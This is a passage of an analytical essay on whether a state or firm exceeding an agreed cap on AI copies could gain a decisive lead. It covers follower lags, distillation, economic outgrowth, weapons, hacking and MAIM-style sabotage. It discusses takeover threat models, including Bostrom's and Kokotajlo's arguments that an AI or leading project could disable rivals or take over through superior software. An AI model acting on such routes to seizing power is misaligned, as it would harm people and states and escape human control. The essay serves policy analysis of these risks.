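### How far behind are today's followers?

The best available measurements of D compare leading AI models with followers' models. Many followers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results.

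| Followers | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months |
| Chinese models, since 2023 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, mid-2026 | AISI's hacking tests | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

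The four-month figure is a low estimate of the followers' lag. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and counted back to the latest date when the leading model wasn't significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months. The best models have been gaining roughly 17 points a year, so the average gap of eight points also amounts to nearly six months.

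The true lag may be longer. Open models have lagged by roughly eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions, compared with four to six months on those with public ones. Leading companies also don't release all their best models. Benchmarks can also make a follower look more useful than it is. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model for economically valuable work, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

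Whether open models' lag behind closed ones is growing or shrinking depends on the skill. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from its 2025 range of six to ten months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a February model on short hacking tasks, but got only as far as a model from the previous November on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in April, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those jumps as quickly.

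These followers stayed close with far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This suggests that compliant rivals could stay close to a defector running ten times the permitted number of copies, since they would have fewer copies but could have as many chips for experiments. However, today's followers can study and use the leaders' models, which a defector might not allow.

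### How followers catch up

Knowing that something is possible makes it easier to reproduce. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. But even a follower that understands an advance immediately may need three months to train a new model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime.

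A follower can also train its model on the leader's answers, which is usually called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About four billion tokens of output are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Distillation works less well for small models. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

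Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several-fold but doesn't eliminate it. Imitating the leaders' methods helps less, because leaders can copy followers too, especially when the followers publish their work. Epoch AI also doesn't expect laboratories with few chips to make more discoveries of their own, since experiments need chips and richer companies can hire the best researchers.

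It adds that a leading company may eventually widen its lead by running more of the best AI models on its own research, even if its advantage in chips stays the same. A defector would be trying to do this. Today's lags arose when this effect was still small, so a defector might get further ahead than they suggest.

### Do cheaper models converge on the best?

A follower might stay behind forever and still become almost as good. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training a model with a leader whose budget starts at $1,000 and grows about 3.6-fold a year. Better chips and algorithms help both, multiplying what each dollar can do by about four every year. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and falls as effective training compute, C, rises:

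loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Every tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. With these numbers, the gap in loss between the two developers peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending over 300,000 times as much.

The low-budget developer falls further behind in time, though. After ten years, its model is only as good as the leader's was after about five. A defector's lead in months can therefore keep growing while the capability gap shrinks.

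Whether the difference shrinks depends on the metric. A later paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that scores with a maximum always converge, because both sides eventually approach it. Under mild conditions, a score without a maximum converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is extremely slow. The length of task a model can complete has no obvious maximum, so a leader may keep its advantage on that metric.

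Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 99.9%. They look almost equal on a test of single steps, but if a job has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, the first model completes it in about 0.004% of attempts and the second in about 37%. Small differences can also matter a lot when models compete directly, as MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of the earlier paper, points out. Compliant rivals might therefore soon match a defector at routine office work but keep losing to it at long projects or in contests between attackers and defenders.

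Neither paper models a breach of a cap. Both compare training budgets that grow further apart every year, while a defector with a constant k has a fixed multiple of its rivals' copies. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their result holds for models that learn from their own attempts instead of human text. Learning this way is how AI might acquire skills that no person has.

### Why a secret project might leak less

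Leading AI companies help their followers by selling access to their models and announcing what they have achieved. A defector that wants to hide its breach can do less of both. If it never shows its best model to outsiders, rivals can't train on that model's answers and may not know which result to aim for. It could use the model only for its own research and sell a weaker one. If it held each model back for six months and rivals took four months after release to match it, they would be ten months behind the defector's internal technology.

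This secrecy would cost the defector sales and might make it harder to attract investors. The defector would also have to stop employees from talking or moving to competitors. A firm that needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips can't hide everything, but a state could fund a secret project from taxes.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Diffusion matters even more when the lead is economic. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could produce over 99% of world output without conquering anyone. Once AI and robots can do most work, a country can use its output to build more of them, which then produce more output. He argues that growth might then keep accelerating. If larger economies also grow faster, a country that starts with a larger economy will extend its lead.

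Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. A country with 60% of world output initially grows at 6% a year, and everyone else, trading as a single bloc with 40%, grows at 4%. After ten years the country produces 69% of world output, after 15 years 86% and after 16 years 93%. If both economies grew at the same steady rate, the country's share would stay at 60%.

Davidson puts the threshold at half of world output because of trade. The United States produces about a quarter, so if it stopped trading with everyone else, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Only a country larger than all the others combined can be sure of growing faster than they do. The same condition applies to pooled research, where the defector needs more research effort than all the rivals that share their research combined.

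A country could pass the threshold through an early lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar change would take the United States to about 70%. A 25% share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, it would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so they could also try to outgrow everyone else as a bloc.

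Breaking a cap on AI copies would probably not give the defector a decisive advantage by itself. A state with a quarter of world output would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world to produce half of the total. In Jones and Tonetti's central estimate, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by only about 18%. The defector would also need robots and factories, which take time to build.

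No country can make everything it needs, either. The United States would struggle to produce advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled every year, its output would recover in about 19 months. The country might not have to stop trading, since the threat alone could win it better terms.

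His main reason for doubt is that technology spreads between countries. During the twentieth century, countries such as Japan and China grew faster than the United States partly by adopting technology that already existed. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell their AI abroad, because much of the world's labour, machinery and raw materials are there. For example, American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots. Because the robots would be in Germany, engineers there could take them apart and the government could tax the profits.

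Stopping this would require a government to ban profitable exports, guard against spies and hackers, and accept lower output in the short run. Davidson thinks a country could probably outgrow the world if it made a large, well-coordinated effort, but he isn't sure any would. A small group that had seized power might try, or an alliance might do it to weaken its enemies. American export controls on AI chips are already a limited step in that direction.

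Such an alliance might also fail to form because potential members fear that a smaller bloc within it would later outgrow them in the same way. If the world consisted of 100 equally rich people, 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson finds this objection weak, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a government can stop parts of its own country from breaking away.

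### Can copying keep up with automated research?

Those who expect a decisive lead reply that people copy technology at human speed. If AI makes the leader's progress a hundred times as fast, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress at the old pace. Engineers elsewhere might still need months to take apart a new machine and work out how to build it, and by then it would be obsolete.

Automation could also reduce leaks, because a laboratory run almost entirely by AI copies has far fewer people who might spy or talk than one run by thousands of employees. Better AI might also protect the laboratory's computers from hackers. On this view, a lead of months could be enough even for a fairly small country, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

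The argument is strongest if the leader has advanced AI and everyone else has only human engineers. If the others have good AI too, it can help them copy faster, and copying should still be easier than inventing because they start with a product or a published result. Compliant rivals would have similar AI from the start. Rivals may also learn less from spies and hackers than from sales and publications, which automation doesn't stop.

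However, rivals that start with AI similar to the defector's might not keep up. If progress accelerated enough, a rival six months behind might have AI too weak to understand the defector's newest designs. If software progress then slowed near some limit, the rivals would catch up in software and could begin copying the hardware. That could still be too late if the defector had built enough industry by then.

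### Firms and states

A single firm would find it much harder than a state to outgrow the world. Davidson considers this outcome unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The firm would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more physical capital than everyone else combined while the monopoly lasted.

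Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, so the firm couldn't just buy enough. He generously assumes that it obtains $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before a competitor catches up in AI. If its capital doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion (2^9 × $1 trillion). The table shows how much this result depends on the doubling time, assuming the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow.

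| Doubling time | Firm's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | under 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | about 2 years and 2 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | about 8 years and 8 months |

Davidson originally expected that, soon after AI could match people at most work, physical capital would double about once a year, so he thought the firm would probably fail. He later decided the nine months should start after a burst of software progress, when the firm's AI would be much more capable, which makes faster doubling more plausible. But the firm would also need companies like ASML to cooperate, and they could demand a large share of the profits or wait a few months and deal with a competitor.

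A firm also lacks a state's legal powers to tax people, commandeer chips or forbid other companies to export technology. Its own government could break it up, seize its data centres or make it share its models. Davidson expects the government to have strong security reasons to step in, because a firm with so much industry could use that industry to build military power. A state has no government above it, though other states might use force against it.

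But a firm is usually better coordinated than a state. Its managers can refuse any sale that would help rivals catch up, while companies within a state compete for foreign customers and spread the state's technology by selling to them. A state that took control of its leading AI firm could have both advantages. It could protect the firm's monopoly, give it land and electricity, and stop other companies from selling the technology abroad.

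## Could a lead of months be enough for dominance?

A country would need years to outgrow the rest of the world economically, but a defector could try to win by force much sooner. Military dominance can come before economic dominance. By 1700, European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, although world economic growth had barely begun to speed up. A defector would have to turn its better software into weapons its rivals couldn't match, and use them before the rivals caught up.

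### From software to weapons

Before a new weapon can win a war, engineers have to design and test it, factories have to produce it in quantity, and soldiers have to learn to use it. As with new drugs, extra AI copies mainly speed up the design, not the slow physical steps that follow.

These delays don't necessarily use up the lead. Suppose a defector finishes designing a new drone 16 months before its rivals finish theirs, and each side then needs 24 months to deliver the first ones. The defector's drones arrive in month 24 and the rivals' in month 40, so for 16 months only the defector has the weapon. If its factory makes 1,000 drones a month, the defector has 16,000 when its rivals receive their first.

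But the delay also gives the rivals two years to notice. If they copy the design four months after the defector finishes it, their drones arrive in month 28, when the defector has only 4,000. They could also attack the defector's factory before it opens, or build more factories than the defector, since a cap on AI copies doesn't limit factories.

Better software for existing weapons avoids most of the delay. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might take over without any new physical technology, through better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, analysing intelligence and spreading propaganda. A lead of a few months is more useful in software, because an army can update its drones much faster than it can replace them.

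But few leads would be large enough to overcome everyone else's resources. In Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. By the same arithmetic, a firm with $100 billion would need a hundredfold gain, which is far more than it would plausibly get from running ten times as many copies. Another participant objected that a project only has to defeat the armies that could stop it, not outproduce the whole economy. Christiano replied that war also takes large investments in people and equipment, and that governments would probably seize a dominant firm's assets before it could seize theirs.

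### How a short lead might be enough

Bostrom thinks competing AI projects could easily be months or years apart, as the superpowers were in the Cold War. By his count, the second country to build an atomic bomb was about 49 months behind the first. The gap was about 36 months for the hydrogen bomb and 60 for missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads, but between one and four months for satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles.

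Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead is decisive. An AI takes a year to go from human level to far beyond it. Progress is fairly slow for nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and is then explosive for the last three. The leading project finishes in month 12, but the second project, which started six months later, doesn't reach the explosive stage until month 15. Bostrom thinks the leader could use the three months in between to disable its competitors.

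KatjaGrace points out that most improvements before the explosive stage come from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is also improving fast. The example also assumes that the AI can quickly turn its intelligence into power over its rivals' computers, people or weapons.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a short lead could be enough even without such an explosion. He claims that at several points in the last 300 years, a leading country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. A few warships of a new type could defeat a fleet of the old type. He guesses that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. One objection is that a Germany sent back to 1910 would have lost the foreign supplies its army depended on.

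Kokotajlo reasons that if AI makes progress 10 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, a 3-year lead should be worth what a 30-year lead was then, and if it makes progress 100 times as fast, a 0.3-year lead should be. By this rule, a 16-month lead would be decisive if progress were at least 22 times as fast as in the industrial era. If rivals could copy a defector's advances in four months, progress would have to be 90 times as fast for the defector's lead to be decisive.

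He thought a project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It wouldn't need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, as long as its rivals didn't pool their secrets. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that some project would gain the ability to take over.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Suppose the leader has 120 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten ideas a month, so they are 12 months behind. If general progress then makes the rivals ten times as fast, the same 120 ideas put them only 1.2 months behind. The lead needed for domination also shrinks, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has a thirtieth of the lead it needs. Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if its stock of secrets grows too.

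Kokotajlo thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. If breaking a cap gave a defector three times the research effort of each of four rivals, the defector would account for 43% of the total effort. But the 30% threshold is only a guess, and tripling the number of copies would triple research effort only if experiments and staff grew as well.

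### Small armies that beat empires

Kokotajlo argues in an essay on the conquistadors that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes defeat a much larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he captured the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro took the Inca emperor hostage in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies with more cannons.

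Kokotajlo doubts that the Europeans' better weapons, ships and armour alone explain these victories. He argues that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they probably wouldn't have conquered Mexico. He also credits the Europeans' skill at strategy and diplomacy, much of it learned in earlier conquests. An AI might gain a similar advantage over people through intelligence instead of experience.

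Critics think Kokotajlo overlooked smallpox. By some estimates it killed between 60% and 90% of the Incas, including an emperor and his heir, whose deaths set off a civil war before Pizarro attacked. Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late 19th century, when quinine protected them against malaria. Kokotajlo replied that even with 90% of their strength gone, the Aztecs and Incas were far stronger than the Spanish, and that disease didn't help Afonso. The critics answered that a society that loses 90% of its people can no longer organise its defence, and that Afonso took ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo at first said that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books.

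Even without the dispute over smallpox, the cases are weak evidence about a defector. The Spanish depended heavily on local allies. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spanish exploited existing conflicts, and their opponents knew little about the Spanish. A defector could use its copies to look for similar divisions among its rivals, but the rivals could use AI advisers of similar quality to recognise the attempt. The Spanish also took 40 years to complete their control of Peru.

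### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a longer lead than a defector is likely to get, but it did not dominate the world. It had two main options, and one was to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to, before the Soviets could build a bomb. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the mathematician John von Neumann advocated this preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell supported the idea at times. The other option was to use the monopoly to create a world government that would stop anyone else from building bombs. In 1946 the United States proposed a milder version, the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused because the communist countries were a minority at the United Nations.

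Members of KatjaGrace's reading group disagreed about whether force would have worked. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities with its few bombs and made more before the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army, and most of its industry, to Germany in 1941 and 1942. American bombers would also have had to get past Soviet air defences, and Stalin might have overrun the rest of Europe in response. The second view is more convincing, because destroying a few cities doesn't give the attacker control of a country.

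The United States may also have been unwilling to take the risk. A government might refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination or its own destruction, while a reckless ruler or an AI might accept it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state win, from an overwhelming one, which would let it win while losing almost nothing. Even if the United States had a decisive advantage in the late 1940s, it clearly lacked an overwhelming one.

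In some ways, a defector would be worse off than the United States was in 1945. The Soviet Union had no bombs then, but compliant rivals would have AI from the start, and some already have nuclear weapons. Rivals could also copy the technology more quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still needed four more years, partly because it had to build reactors and produce its own bomb material. A rival that steals an AI model's weights needs only enough chips to run them.

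But AI, unlike a bomb, can help design a better version of itself, so a defector's lead might grow in a way the American nuclear lead could not. The nuclear monopoly is therefore good evidence that a temporary lead in one weapon needn't bring domination, but weaker evidence about a lead in a technology that speeds up research on every other weapon.

### Copies as hackers

Extra copies increase offensive power most directly in cyber operations, where the attacker needs no factory and can immediately assign each new copy to another target. Long attacks, such as the 32-step one AISI simulated, are harder because one failure can stop the whole attack.

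Suppose all 32 steps have to succeed. If a copy gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.08% of attempts. A hundred attempts give an 8% chance of at least one success, and a thousand give 55%. A better model that gets each step right 95% of the time reaches 58% in four attempts. Greater reliability at each step can therefore help an attacker more than hundreds of times as many copies. The calculation also assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defenders, but a thousand attempts are more likely to alert them than four.

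An operator can also use more computing power on each attempt, for example by letting a copy check its work or recover from mistakes. The cap allows compliant rivals to do this too.

They can also use their copies for defence. Suppose a widely used program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and each copy has a 1% chance of finding any given flaw. The table shows how many flaws would remain for a defector to find. With 1,000 copies, the defector would find practically all of those.

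| Copies looking for flaws to repair | Flaws left for the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| One rival's 100 copies | 366 |
| Four rivals' 400 copies, sharing what they find | 18 |

Sharing helps a lot because a single repair can protect everyone who uses the program. Defenders may also have the source code, which makes flaws easier to find. If attackers and defenders run the same model, their copies will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders who start early. But an attacker may need only one of the 18 remaining flaws, and many users install repairs late or never. Christiano thought a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible.

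Hacking also doesn't let an attacker occupy territory, and victims can eventually repair or replace their computers. A defector might gain more by attacking its rivals' AI projects than by attacking their power grids. If it corrupted a three-month training run, it could add up to three months to its lead.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

A defector that wanted complete domination would have to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons before they could fire them. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this reliably. States can make the computers that control their weapons hard to hack by disconnecting them from outside networks. An attacker might send swarms of tiny drones to jam missile launchers, but dozens of warheads would probably survive. If a rival had 600 and the attack disabled 95% of them, 30 would remain.

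This protects a nuclear state against conquest but not against every use of a defector's lead. The state can't credibly threaten nuclear war over every lost market or hacked company. A state without nuclear weapons has to rely on allies for protection.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose acting earlier. They argue that a country close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Fear of sabotage should then deter every country from pursuing superintelligence. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and compares it with how the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual assured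 destruction.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and estimates how likely each is if the previous ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
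| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of these claims gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as proposed. Each claim has serious objections. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might not see the danger in time. It might also expect to catch up by copying or theft. An attack on American soil could start a nuclear war, and the United States might continue developing AI anyway, in underground data centres or by spreading its training runs over many sites.

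Critics also point out that there is no clear moment when sabotage becomes justified, because AI improves gradually and a leader can keep each step too small to provoke an attack. Delaney replies that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility probably makes it more careful. A rival could also begin with small cyberattacks, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

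A cap on copies would partly solve this problem, because all the parties would have agreed on a number not to exceed. A defector could still exceed it by 5%, then by 10%, and dare the others to go to war over each increase. The cap would also let rivals demand only that the defector return to its permitted number of copies, which is much easier to accept than abandoning advanced AI.

Sabotage that delayed the defector by six months could cancel a modest lead, provided the defector didn't sabotage its rivals in return. Extra copies may make sabotage harder by helping the defector protect its software, but they don't protect the buildings, cables and power supplies that all its copies depend on.

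### How early rivals have to respond

The time available depends on how quickly the defector builds a lead. The table shows how long a defector with ten times its rivals' copies would need to get 4, 12 or 36 months ahead, assuming λ = 0.5, copies and experiments initially in balance, and no copying by rivals. Kokotajlo thought a lead of roughly 4 months would be decisive if progress became 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, and roughly 36 months if it became 10 times as fast.

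| Lead | Experiments also grow tenfold | Experiments fixed, σ = 0.7 | Experiments fixed, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 22 months | 34 months |
| 36 months | 17 months | 5.4 years | 8.6 years |

Rivals therefore have much longer to react if the defector is short of chips for experiments. They have even longer because the defector must also turn its lead into weapons, which none of these times includes.

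They can use this time only if they know about the breach. In 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles in paper filters after the first Soviet nuclear test, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe their monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. An AI breakthrough would probably leave no such physical trace. Extra chips and electricity use might be visible, but extra copies running on existing chips might not be.

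Some responses have to be ready before the breach. A state can't build a nuclear deterrent in a few months, and defenders have to repair flaws before the defector exploits them. Saboteurs may need months to get access to a data centre's computers or staff. They also have to act before the defector moves its chips underground or spreads them over many sites. Strong security makes sabotage harder, which is why Delaney lists weaker security for AI projects among the measures that supporters of MAIM might favour. But weaker security would also help thieves and terrorists.

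Cutting off chips and trade works more slowly, because an embargo can stop a defector from buying the chips to reach a larger k but can't stop the copies running on chips it already has. An embargo works best if the cap agreement imposes it automatically, so that suppliers don't spend months arguing about whether to stop deliveries.

A coalition also needs time. Kokotajlo thinks countries would find it harder to share AI research than to join an embargo, because research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. Face-to-face contact may matter less once AI copies do most of the research, but governments would still hesitate to share military secrets. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States hid their codebreaking and atomic bomb projects from their Soviet ally.

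Suppose the compliant rivals need three months to discover a breach, two to agree to pool their research and three to train a joint model. That gives the defector eight months. If its experiments grew tenfold along with its copies, it is 17 months ahead when the joint model is ready, compared with about four and a half months if its experiments stayed fixed and σ is 0.7.
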